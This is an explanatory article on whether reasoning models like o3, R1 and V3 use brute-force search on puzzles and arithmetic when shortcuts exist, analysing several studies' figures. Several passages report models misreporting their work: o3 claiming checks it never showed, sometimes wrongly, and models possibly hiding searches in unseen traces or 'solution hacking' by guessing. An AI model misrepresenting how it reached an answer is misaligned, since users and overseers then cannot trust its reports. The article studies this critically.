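# Do reasoning models use brute-force search when a more creative solution exists, and does training cause it?

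## What counts as brute force, and what counts as a creative solution?

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are two early examples. These models are good at mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, which often have more than one route to the answer. A solver can check every possibility in turn, or notice something that makes most of the checking unnecessary. Researchers have asked how often reasoning models check possibilities when a shortcut exists, and whether their training is the reason. Some puzzles and a way of sorting the answers are enough to test the first question, but the second needs evidence from training itself. Both questions are hard to settle without a clear line between checking possibilities and noticing a shortcut, and that line is blurry.

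### How a reasoning model works and learns

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model first produces a reasoning trace, which contains its working, and then a visible response, which gives the user the solution. Formatting separates the two parts. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, includes a template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

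Users often see only the final answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* distinguishes "reasoning tokens" from ordinary output. Anthropic hides the thinking text of recent Claude models by default, though developers can opt in to a summary. The visible response may omit or tidy up what the trace contains, so a reader who sees only a neat answer can't rule out that it followed a messy search.

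Much of the skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. All major general-purpose models now go through this kind of training to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The relevant variant is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes one or more complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts. The program checks each rollout's answer, and correct rollouts get a fixed reward while the others get nothing. An update to the model then makes text like the correct rollouts more likely, and the cycle repeats. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and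 competition mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could verify.

DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. It sampled 16 rollouts for each question and 32 questions for each update, over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for keeping to the template, and deliberately left the reasoning otherwise unconstrained. Apart from the template, this is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An exhaustive search and a three-line proof therefore get the same reward if they reach the same answer.

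### Drawing the line

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, took 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website, and sorted models' answers by method. They define a brute-force solution as a "simple, exhaustive search strategy" that goes through the possibilities until it finds an answer. This works when there are few possibilities but becomes impractical as their number grows. They define a creative solution as an "innovative, insight-driven approach" that reframes the problem or exploits a shortcut, which usually leaves little to compute.

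Under these definitions, some solutions are neither brute force nor creative. For example, solving a pair of simultaneous equations by the textbook method requires no search and no particular insight. But the LLM judge in the study (a language model that labels another model's output, in this case o3) could only label an answer as brute force or not, so an answer labeled "not brute force" may be routine rather than creative.

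The judge also used a broader definition of brute force than the headline one. Its instructions listed the use of code, guess-and-check, and calculations that a person could not ordinarily do as common traits. This seems too broad, because a program can implement a clever algorithm, and multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one step is beyond most people but involves no search. The study's brute-force rates may therefore include some answers found without exhaustive search. The narrower sense, finding the answer by systematically trying possibilities, is more useful because the question is whether a model searches at all, whatever tool it uses.

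### Sandy and Sue

One Braingle puzzle shows the difference well. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most one million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have the same amount. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. How much does each have?

If k is the number of dollars that changes hands, the first clue means that Sue has 2k dollars more than Sandy. The second means that if Sandy gives Sue k dollars, Sue will have twice as much as Sandy. Sandy therefore has 5k dollars and Sue has 7k.

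From here a solver can try values of k. Since 7k can't exceed a million, k is at most 142,857. For each value, the solver works out 7k, moves its first digit to the end, and checks whether the result is 5k. Starting from 1, the search succeeds at k = 76,923, but it must continue to 142,857 to show that there is no second answer. This takes a computer a moment but would take a person weeks.

The other route starts by asking what moving a digit does to a number. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, with first digit d, and the remaining digits form the number R. Then

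Sue's amount = d·10^(n−1) + R, and Sandy's amount = 10R + d.

An operation on written digits has become ordinary algebra, and this is the insight on which the short solution rests. The amounts are in the ratio 7 to 5, so 7(10R + d) = 5(d·10^(n−1) + R), which rearranges to

R = d(5·10^(n−1) − 7) / 65.

R is a whole number, so 65 = 5 × 13 must divide the numerator. The bracketed term is 7 less than a multiple of 5, so 5 does not divide it and must divide d. Since d is a first digit, it must be 5. Then R = (5·10^(n−1) − 7)/13, and only n is left to find. One-digit amounts don't work because moving the only digit changes nothing, and the only seven-digit amount allowed, 1,000,000, doesn't begin with 5. For lengths two to six, the numerators are 43, 493, 4,993, 49,993 and 499,993, and only the last is divisible by 13, giving R = 38,461. So n = 6, Sue has 538,461 dollars and Sandy has 384,615.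 The published solution, in Braingle's *How Many Dollars*, uses the same method and adds that the next length that works is twelve digits, far beyond the limit.

Han and colleagues gave the puzzle to o3 twice. With no special instructions, the model derived the ratio and then wrote "A direct check shows the unique solution is", followed by the two amounts. The researchers infer that it tried every possible value, which is plausible, but the visible response contains no checking. The puzzle and its answer are also on a public website, so the model may have partly remembered the answer. When they told it to avoid brute force, the model produced the digit formula, but it still went straight from the formula to n = 6 and d = 5 without showing how it had excluded the alternatives.

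### A scale with no natural cut

The short solution still ends in a small search, over five lengths. And the long one begins with a piece of algebra that has already removed most of the work. Each thing a solver notices about the puzzle takes away some of the cases:

| What the solver uses | Cases left to check |
|---|---|
| Only the limit of one million on Sue's amount | 1,000,000 |
| The 7 to 5 ratio | 142,857 |
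| The ratio, and the fact that Sue's amount must begin with 5 | 15,873 |
| The digit formula | 45 |
| The digit formula and divisibility by 5 | 5 |

The middle row shows an intermediate method that neither of o3's answers used. Sandy's amount is a multiple of 5, so it ends in 0 or 5. Its last digit is Sue's first digit, which can't be 0, so Sue's amount begins with 5. Only 15,873 multiples of 7 below a million begin with 5. A solver who noticed this and then tried all 15,873 would have used both a real insight and brute force. It therefore makes more sense to compare how much search an answer leaves in place with how much an available insight would have removed than to label the answer as one or the other.

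Han and colleagues allow for this mixture elsewhere in their study, where they had o3 break solutions into steps and label each step creative or rudimentary. The human solutions to the mathematics puzzles averaged 6.4 steps, of which only 2.0 were creative. One puzzle asks for an arrangement of the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 that is prime in both directions, with every neighbouring pair of digits also prime in both directions. The insight is that a 9 can stand only next to a 7, because 91, 93 and 99 are not prime. Combined with the rules for the other pairs, this cuts the 2,520 possible arrangements to nine. The human solver then tests those nine, which doesn't count against the solution.

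These labels are unreliable, though. In the same human solutions to the hardest mathematics puzzles, which averaged 7.8 steps, o3 labelled an average of 2.1 steps creative and DeepSeek's R1 labelled 3.9. For the prime puzzle, R1 even labelled the statement of the final answer creative. Han and colleagues suspect that R1 labelled steps creative for making progress rather than for being original.

### What brute force is not

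The length of a response doesn't reliably show whether a model used brute force. Asked for two whole numbers whose squares differ by 73, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote several hundred words, explaining what a whole number is, justifying every sign and verifying the result. But its method was the standard short argument. The difference of two squares factors into (A − B)(A + B), and 73 is prime, so the factors are 1 and 73 and the numbers are 37 and 36. The only step resembling a search was checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 73. o3's first answer to Sandy and Sue takes only a few lines, but if Han and colleagues read it correctly, those lines summarize a search through more than a hundred thousand cases.

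Guessing also differs from systematic search, although the instructions to the judge put them under the same heading. A systematic search will find an answer if there is one in the range, and if it finishes, it has also ruled out any others, whereas a guess guarantees neither. Another puzzle in the set asks for a number that is not a palindrome but whose cube is. A DeepSeek model tried some small numbers, skipped about, and settled on 26, even though it had calculated that 26 cubed is 17,576, which is not a palindrome. Brute force would have done better here, because checking numbers in order would eventually reach 2,201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601. When o3 broke this response into steps, it labelled the jump to 26 creative.

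Some answers also report a search that may never have happened. Han and colleagues found that o3 would claim uniqueness with phrases such as "detailed checking shows", sometimes even when counterexamples existed. The "direct check" in the Sandy and Sue answer could be another case of this, although that answer was correct. To fix the problem, they instructed the model to list and exclude every alternative explicitly. This made it justify its claims but could also push it into brute-force enumeration that the problem didn't need.

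Finally, how many times a model is run on a problem is separate from the method it uses in each attempt. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% by sampling several solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. People sometimes call this brute force because it uses a lot of computation, but each attempt could be a tidy proof or an exhaustive search. Repeated sampling is closest to brute force when a program keeps sampling until an answer passes a check. The program is then searching by trial and error over whole attempts, but the model could still be using any method within each one.

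## How often do models search exhaustively when a puzzle has a short solution?

The most direct evidence comes from the Braingle puzzles. When the published solution to a mathematics puzzle avoided brute force, DeepSeek's V3 still used it 36% of the time, R1 16%, and o3, the strongest model tested, 11%. On these puzzles, o3 used brute force only slightly more often than the people who wrote the solutions. These models all date from around the start of 2025. The evidence on newer models is less direct and mostly concerns harder problems.

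### The experiment

Han and colleagues began with the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that Braingle's users had rated hardest. College students from a mathematics club read all of them and removed the ambiguous ones. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge, so when a model fails to solve one, it is probably because it didn't find the right idea, not because it lacked a fact.

Seven models attempted the puzzles. Three were the reasoning models o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another was V3, an ordinary chat model that does its working in the visible response. The other three were smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. The figures here are for the plainest prompt, in which the researchers asked each model to spell out all its reasoning and told it that it was an excellent mathematician, "willing to perform very long chains of reasoning when necessary".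 That wording isn't quite neutral, since it could encourage a model to work through cases one by one. Other versions of the prompt discouraged brute force or added hints, which usually lowered the rates.

o3 judged all the answers, including its own, for correctness as well as method. For correctness, it compared each final answer with the published one. The researchers checked 20 of its correctness verdicts for each model and agreed with all of them, but that check didn't cover the brute-force labels. By o3's grading, o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles and 68.4% of the logic puzzles. R1 solved 66.8% and 44.6%, and V3 58.0% and 37.8%.

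The brute-force rates include both right and wrong answers, so they measure how often a model tried brute force, whether or not it worked.

### Models against the published solutions

Some puzzles have no better method than trying the possibilities, so a model's brute-force rate means little without a comparison. o3 therefore also labelled Braingle's own human solutions. On the mathematics puzzles, V3 and the human both used brute force in 9.6% of cases, only V3 did in 31.2%, only the human did in 3.6%, and neither did in 55.6%. The 31.2% is the most relevant figure, because in those cases another method was available and V3 didn't use it.

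The last column below divides that share by all the puzzles whose published solution doesn't use brute force. It is the closest measure here of how often a model searches when it doesn't have to.

| Puzzles and model | Only the model used brute force | Only the human did | Model's total rate | Model's rate when the human avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: V3 | 31.2% | 3.6% | 40.8% | 36% |
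| Mathematics: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 5.9% | 24.1% | 19% |
| Mathematics: R1 | 14.0% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 16% |
| Mathematics: o3 | 9.5% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 11% |
| Logic: V3 | 32.4% | 3.6% | 38.8% | 36% |
| Logic: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 17% |
| Logic: R1 | 13.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% | 15% |
| Logic: o3 | 15.9% | 6.5% | 17.9% | 17% |

Han and colleagues conclude that brute force becomes less common as models get larger and more capable. Their figures fit capability better than size. V3 is far larger than the three imitation models, but its rate on mathematics was higher than their 34% to 38%. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, and V3's rate was about double R1's, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which reasoning training causes brute force. A low rate isn't always a good sign, since the smallest model used brute force on only 22.8% of the logic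 puzzles but solved just 4% of them.

V3 clearly used brute force on more mathematics puzzles than the human solvers did. There were 78 puzzles on which only the model used it and 9 on which only the human did. For o3, the split was 19 to 15. If o3 and the human solvers were equally prone to brute force, each of the 34 puzzles on which they differed would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 15 would occur about 61% of the time. So the mathematics results don't show that o3 uses brute force more than people do. R1's split of 35 to 18 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one at least that uneven about 3% of the time.

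On logic puzzles, o3's gap is wider. o3 used brute force where the published human solution didn't on about 32 puzzles, and the reverse happened on about 13. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So o3, the best model in the study, did use brute force more often than the published solutions, but only on one of the two puzzle sets.

The o3 data is incomplete, though. The tables cover all 250 puzzles in each set, apparently including those the students rejected, but the o3 percentages match totals of only 199 mathematics answers and 201 logic answers. The researchers left out empty responses, and o3 returned nothing for some of the hardest puzzles. This may not explain all the missing answers, because the separate breakdown by category seems to include about 236 of o3's mathematics answers, with a brute-force rate of about 12%.

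The missing puzzles may also differ from the rest. Brute force accounted for 13.2% of the published solutions across all 250 mathematics puzzles, but only 11.0% among the 199 in the o3 comparison, so about 11 of the 51 missing puzzles (22%) had a brute-force solution. If o3 would also have used brute force more often on those 51, its true rate is somewhat higher than 13%.

### What the comparison can miss

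The human brute-force rate probably understates how often people use brute force on a puzzle that is new to them, because the published solutions don't record how anyone solved the puzzles. Half of the mathematics solutions are under 110 words long, and whoever wrote one may have known the trick from the start or left out failed attempts. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that some models' solutions were longer than the human ones because people don't usually write down their trial and error.

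The same problem affects the models, some more than others. R1 so often gave only a final answer, with no working for a judge to label, that the researchers used a different DeepSeek model to count the steps in solutions. V3 has no separate reasoning trace, so any attempts it writes out appear in its response. Part of the gap between V3 and R1 could therefore come from how much of each model's work is visible.

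On the mathematics puzzles, o3's solutions averaged 8.2 steps, of which it labelled 1.9 creative, while the human solutions averaged 6.4 steps, of which 2.0 were creative. o3 seems to have had about as many ideas as the human solvers but done more routine work around them. On the logic puzzles, where o3's excess use of brute force was clearer, its solutions were not longer, averaging 8.1 steps against 8.6 for the human solutions. This doesn't contradict the brute-force labels, because the counting method treats checking all candidates as a single step, however many there are.

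### Which puzzles draw out brute force

The rates vary far more between kinds of puzzle than between the human solutions and o3. These are the plain-prompt rates for the mathematics set:

| Kind of puzzle | V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 85.0% | 62.5% | 35.0% | 26.3% |
| Special number | 65.5% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 35.7% |
| Logic | 53.3% | 29.6% | 26.7% | 17.9% |
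| Pattern | 43.3% | 20.7% | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| Number theory | 37.1% | 34.3% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Combinatorics | 24.0% | 16.7% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Algebra | 22.8% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 20.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

Arithmetic puzzles and special number puzzles together make up about a fifth of the mathematics set but account for about half of o3's brute-force answers. In an arithmetic puzzle, the solver adds symbols to given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can be made to equal 90 by writing 3/4 × 5!, since 5! is 120. A solver might notice that 90 is three quarters of 120, but trying combinations is the natural approach, and there may not be much of a shortcut. In a special number puzzle, the solver looks for a number with unusual properties, such as the smallest that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1,729, which is 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Han and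 colleagues say such puzzles sometimes depend on "lucky" observations.

Number theory puzzles more often have a real shortcut. In one, a cog with 242 teeth meshes with others that have 160, 64 and 22, and the solver must find how many times the largest turns before all four return to their starting positions. A solver could test one turn, two turns and so on until one works, but factorising is much quicker. The smallest number that all four tooth counts divide is 2⁶ × 5 × 11² = 38,720, and dividing it by 242 gives 160 turns. Brute force does look like a missed opportunity on a puzzle like this. o3 used it on 12% of the number theory puzzles, compared with 26% for R1 and 37% for V3.

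Geometry has the lowest rate of exhaustive search in the table, probably because questions about lengths or areas rarely come with a list of cases to try.

The breakdown doesn't separate out the puzzles that the human solver also brute-forced. Those may well be concentrated among the arithmetic and special number puzzles, in which case the high rates there are weak evidence that models pass over shortcuts.

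Among the logic puzzles, o3 used brute force most on linguistic puzzles (58%) and on puzzles in which some of the statements are false (50%). In one of the false-statement puzzles, three students each take three of four subjects, and exactly two of each student's four statements are true. Each student skips one subject, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements, few enough for a model to check them all. A classic grid puzzle with five houses and five unknown traits for each has about 25 billion arrangements. On grid puzzles of this general type, o3 used brute force 13% of the time and R1 7%. It would make sense for models to search when there are few arrangements to check, though some of these categories contain only a handful of puzzles.

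V3 doesn't fit that pattern. It received the brute-force label on 64% of the puzzles laid out on a two-dimensional grid, such as working out all the numbers on a bingo card from clues. These puzzles typically have around 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, far more than V3 could have written out, so the label must often mean partial trial and error here rather than exhaustive search.

The puzzles that the models brute-forced were about as difficult as the rest. On Braingle's four-point scale, the mathematics puzzles that o3 brute-forced had an average difficulty of 2.81, against 2.80 for the others. The averages were 2.84 and 2.80 for R1, 2.82 and 2.79 for V3, and 2.83 and 2.80 for the human solvers. On logic, R1's two averages were identical, and the puzzles that V3 brute-forced were slightly easier than the rest. However, all the puzzles come from the hardest 250 of their kind, so the study couldn't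 have detected a difference between easy puzzles and hard ones.

### "Sometimes" or "frequently"?

Han and colleagues describe their result more cautiously in some places than in others. In the abstract of the published version, they write that "there also remain situations" in which models rely on brute force despite a more efficient creative solution. The first point in their conference slides is similarly cautious: models can sometimes find creative solutions to difficult puzzles. But they conclude in the paper that models "frequently default to exhaustive search, especially on harder problems".

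The tables support the cautious version. "Frequently" is fair for V3, which used brute force on more than a third of the puzzles that had another published method, but too strong for R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, which used it on at most one in five. "Especially on harder problems" is based on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the Braingle test on 2026 models. *The Brainteaser dataset* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2025) offers the puzzles to anyone who shares contact details, but lists no results for newer models.

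The closest recent test uses different problems and a different definition. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures what it calls solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer through search, enumeration or guessing when the problem was meant to test a derivation. This occurred in 2.2% of answers to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at the level of the mathematical Olympiads and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 at 11.0%. It was especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers, which fits the high rates on Braingle's arithmetic and special number puzzles.

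These rates measure solution hacking, which differs from brute force as Han and colleagues define it. Solution hacking includes guessing a formula from memory (66% of the physics cases) and guessing an answer (60% of the chemistry cases). But it excludes an exhaustive check of cases if the model justifies that it has covered them all, and Han and colleagues would probably have counted many such checks as brute force. The mathematics figures are the most comparable. The LLM judges flagged 26% of GPT-5.5's mathematics answers and 12% of Kimi-K3's.

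The judges also miss some hacks and raise some false alarms. On 300 solutions experts had labelled, they caught 61% of the hacks, which is why Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But their published figures imply that about a third of the judges' flags were on solutions the experts had cleared, so false alarms offset most of the misses.

One of their examples of a hack seems doubtful. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model replaced the intended derivation with a numerical search and verified only that the product matched. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product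 proves the answer is correct. Taking the sixth root also cut the search to 35 odd numbers. This looks like a useful idea followed by a short search, much like the algebraic solution to Sandy and Sue. If the judges label many such answers as hacks, the hack rates for mathematics are too high.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tested models on networks of points and links, with separate tasks for enumeration, exploration and intuition. On large networks, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.77 on enumeration, below 0.4 on exploration and about 0.1 on intuition. The experiment didn't offer models a choice of method, but the scores suggest that a model with a free choice could have good reason to enumerate.

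*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models make the opposite mistake, looking for a clever answer when a plain one would do. The study compared genuine riddles with questions worded like riddles but containing no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the genuine riddles right but only 30.1% of the imitations, where it often invented a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided the mistake, scoring 97.8% on the genuine riddles and 91.1% on the imitations. Verbal riddles involve no long calculation, so these results don't contradict the Braingle results, but they count against the idea that models generally prefer brute force.

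## Do models fail to find the shortcut, or do they not look for it?

A model that tries every case on a puzzle with a short solution may have been unable to find the shortcut, or it may not have looked for one. A better prompt could get it to look, but if it can't find the shortcut, the task calls for a more capable model. The cause seems to depend on how capable the model is. Stronger models can often use a shortcut when asked, but don't do so by default. Weaker models often can't find the shortcut, or make mistakes when they try to use it.

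Researchers can test the two explanations by telling a model to avoid brute force. If the model simply wasn't looking for the shortcut, it should switch methods and stay as accurate as before, but if it can't find the shortcut, it should keep using brute force or get more answers wrong because it has given up the only method that worked.

Hints are harder to interpret, since a hint may supply an idea that the model lacked or remind it of one that it had. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), an ordinary chat model solved another 23% to 33% of problems when given pieces of a worked reasoning trace. The paper treats this as a sign of latent ability, but the trace may just have supplied ideas that the model lacked. A hint can also fail because the model understands the idea but can't carry it out. In some runs of *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, agents received an idea already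 known to give the best published results. They still scored below the baselines, which suggests that execution held them back more than a lack of ideas. It therefore helps to compare hints with a bare instruction to avoid brute force, which contains no information about the puzzle.

### Telling a model not to search

Han and colleagues made this comparison on the Braingle puzzles. In the discouraging prompt, they told models they would "receive no credit" for brute force, guess-and-check or unnecessary code, or for any step they didn't fully justify. The hints were specific to each puzzle and came from Braingle or from the students who had checked the puzzles. The table gives the share of puzzles on which the model used brute force but the published human solution didn't.

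| Puzzles and model | Plain prompt | Told to avoid brute force | Given a hint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: V3 | 31.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| Mathematics: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 12.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics: R1 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics: o3 | 9.5% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Logic: V3 | 32.4% | 33.6% | 27.6% | 26.0% |
| Logic: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
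| Logic: R1 | 13.7% | 12.4% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Logic: o3 | 15.9% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

On mathematics, the instruction alone more than halved o3's rate, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. R1's rate fell by less, but its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.2%. Both results are what we would expect if the models could have used another method but hadn't been looking for it. V3's rate fell by only about three points and its accuracy slipped from 58.0% to 55.6%, which looks more like a failure to find another method.

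But on the logic puzzles, a hint reduced brute force more than the instruction did for all four models, so failing to find the shortcut seems to matter more there than not looking for it. On mathematics, the instruction reduced brute force more than a hint did for o3 and R1. A hint didn't change R1's rate of brute force on mathematics, even though it raised the model's accuracy to 72.4%. Number theory puzzles often have a shortcut, yet o3 used brute force on about four of them with the plain prompt, two with the instruction and six with a hint. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion.

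The o3 figures are generally based on few puzzles. The mathematics figure fell from 19 of 199 puzzles to 8 of 189, and the ten answers missing from the second total could account for some of the drop.

A bigger problem is that the judge saw only the visible response. When searching earns no credit, a model can still search in its hidden trace and leave the search out of its answer. This is especially easy on arithmetic puzzles, where an expression such as 3/4 × 5! = 90 is a complete answer however many combinations the solver tried first. On those puzzles, the instruction cut o3's brute-force answers from five to one. V3 has no hidden trace, so it had less room to search without showing it, which may partly explain why its rate barely moved. Comparing the length of o3's traces under the two prompts would help show whether it really searched less.

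Han and colleagues describe the effect of prompting inconsistently. They write that it has a "strong influence" on brute force, which fits o3, but conclude that simply discouraging brute force brings "minimal benefit", which fits V3.

### Solutions that models can't summarise

Han and colleagues also tested more directly whether the short solution was beyond a model. They gave each model the human solution to a puzzle and asked for a summary, which o3 judged adequate or inadequate. A model that can't follow a solution when reading it would probably not have found it unaided. The researchers report that models used brute force more often on puzzles whose solutions they couldn't summarise, and suggest that the same barrier explains both failures.

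The results are mixed. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the brute-force rate on mathematics puzzles that the model summarised adequately, followed by the rate on the rest.

| Prompt | V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41.0% / 40.0% | 23.9% / 23.9% | 20.0% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 10.0% |
| Told to avoid brute force | 38.1% / 40.0% | 19.1% / 26.2% | 15.9% / 29.4% | 6.8% / 12.1% |
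| Given a hint | 36.7% / 45.0% | 17.2% / 32.6% | 18.6% / 37.1% | 13.5% / 23.1% |
| Both | 35.7% / 35.0% | 15.7% / 25.0% | 12.6% / 25.7% | 8.8% / 10.8% |

With the plain prompt, these four models used brute force about equally often whether or not they could summarise the solution. The claim holds only for two of the smaller models trained to imitate R1. But the rates differ when the researchers discourage brute force or give a hint. R1's rate then falls on the puzzles it can summarise and rises on the others. This would make sense if models use brute force by default on both kinds of puzzle, and can stop only when they are capable of the alternative.

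That reading is tentative, because R1 failed to summarise only about 35 of the mathematics solutions, and the logic puzzles don't show the same pattern. When told to avoid brute force, o3 used it on 15.2% of the logic puzzles whose solutions it could summarise and 4.9% of those whose solutions it couldn't. Writing a summary is also much easier than finding a solution, so an adequate summary doesn't show that the model could have found the shortcut.

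One column in the original table is mislabelled. Its heading labels the figures as the percentage of each model's summaries that were *inadequate*, but the caption describes them as the percentage that were adequate, and the arithmetic supports the caption. The figure for the 14-billion-parameter imitation model is 65.2%. That model used brute force on 33.1% of the puzzles it summarised adequately, 46.0% of the others and 37.6% overall, which is possible only if about 65% of its summaries were adequate.

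### A clue left until last

In one of Han and colleagues' case studies, o3 misses a shortcut inside a clue. The solver has to find a six-digit number. The longest clue is about the sum of the number and five rearrangements of it: the digits moved one or two places to the left or right, and the two halves swapped. The first and last digits of the sum must match the last two digits of the number, in either order.

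The six numbers are all the possible rotations of the same digits, so each digit appears exactly once in each column. If the digits add up to S, every column also adds up to S, and the total is

S × (100,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1) = 111,111 × S.

In a shorter clue, S is the number formed by the last two digits. If those digits are X and Y, the total ends in Y, and it begins with X unless adding X and Y produces a carry. The clue therefore means only that X + Y is less than 10.

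The published human solution starts with this clue. o3 left it until last and used it to check a candidate, 416,723. It wrote out all six numbers and added them to get 2,555,553, instead of multiplying the candidate's digit sum, 23, by 111,111. Han and colleagues suspect that o3 ranks clues by length or apparent complexity and saves the hardest-looking ones for the end, which they say is usually sensible.

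They also call this long clue "by far the most informative" and say that delaying it left o3 with a much longer list of candidates, but it rules out fewer numbers than one of the short clues. Of the 900,000 six-digit numbers, the long clue alone leaves about 19,000, while the short clue about the digit sum leaves 10,000. Another short clue says that the first two digits have the same sum as the last two. Together, the two short clues leave 717 numbers, and the long clue removes only 215 of those. The order in which o3 used the clues therefore probably made little difference. o3 did miss the pattern even while working through the long clue line by line, but checking a candidate only meant adding six numbers, so a quicker way would have saved little work.

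### Shortcuts in arithmetic

Better evidence that models don't look comes from arithmetic, where researchers can add or remove a shortcut by changing the numbers. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, wrote a program to generate 4,800 multiple-choice questions. They used eight kinds of shortcut, 50 question templates for each, and numbers of roughly two, four, eight and sixteen digits. Each question has three matched versions:

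- **Strong shortcut:** 98 × 34, for example, is 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, or 3,332.
- **Weak shortcut:** a trick helps but leaves some calculation to do.
- **Control:** the numbers offer no effective shortcut.

The benchmark measures whether models notice and use a shortcut instead of ordinary step-by-step calculation. Such calculation doesn't involve searching through possibilities, so the benchmark doesn't measure brute force in that sense.

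The plain prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A second prompt asked models to use "only easy calculations" and to rely on intuition, number sense and estimation, but didn't name any particular shortcut. These are the results for questions with a strong shortcut:

| Model | Shortcut use, plain prompt (4 digits) | Shortcut use, encouraged (4 digits) | Accuracy, plain prompt (8 digits) | Accuracy, encouraged (8 digits) |
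|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 68% | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% | 86% | 57% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 78% | 62% | 57% |

With the plain prompt, every model used a shortcut on fewer than 40% of the four-digit questions. At sixteen digits, the models used one on 37% to 59% of questions, so they seem to find more shortcuts on their own as the calculation gets harder. Encouragement sharply raised shortcut use in all five models. Zhuang and colleagues report a largest accuracy gain of 15 percentage points, for GPT-4.1-mini, but their full results show a gain of 17 for Qwen3-30B. Gains were far larger on some kinds of question, with GPT-4.1-mini rising from 32% to 84% on eight-digit questions that involve comparing fractions by their distance from a landmark such as one half.

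The three more capable models seem to miss shortcuts because they don't look for them. The prompt didn't specify which shortcut to use, but they still found enough good ones to become more accurate. The two models with 8 billion parameters took up shortcuts just as readily but became no more accurate on eight-digit problems, so they seem to struggle with choosing suitable shortcuts or carrying them out.

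All five models are small, and a limit of 512 tokens per response left no room for a long reasoning trace, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models. Shortcuts also can't explain all of the gains, because GPT-4.1-mini improved by 18 points on eight-digit control questions, more than it did where a strong shortcut existed. The second prompt also asked for brief reasoning, which may have helped models finish within the limit. Qwen3-30B provides clearer evidence that shortcuts helped, with a gain of 17 points where there was a strong shortcut and 5 where there was none.

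GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response, including its own, used a shortcut. A human annotator checked 100 of the four-digit responses and found shortcuts in 40% of responses to the plain prompt and 88% of responses to the encouraging one. Both figures are higher than the judge's, so the "under 40%" result may be somewhat too low, but the encouraging prompt clearly produced a large increase.

Encouragement also led models to try shortcuts on questions where none worked. Qwen3-8B did so on 88% of the four-digit control questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 65% to 53%. When asked whether a clever observation would make a problem much faster to solve, GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered no on only 16% of the control questions, though it was 91% accurate at judging whether a finished solution had used a shortcut.

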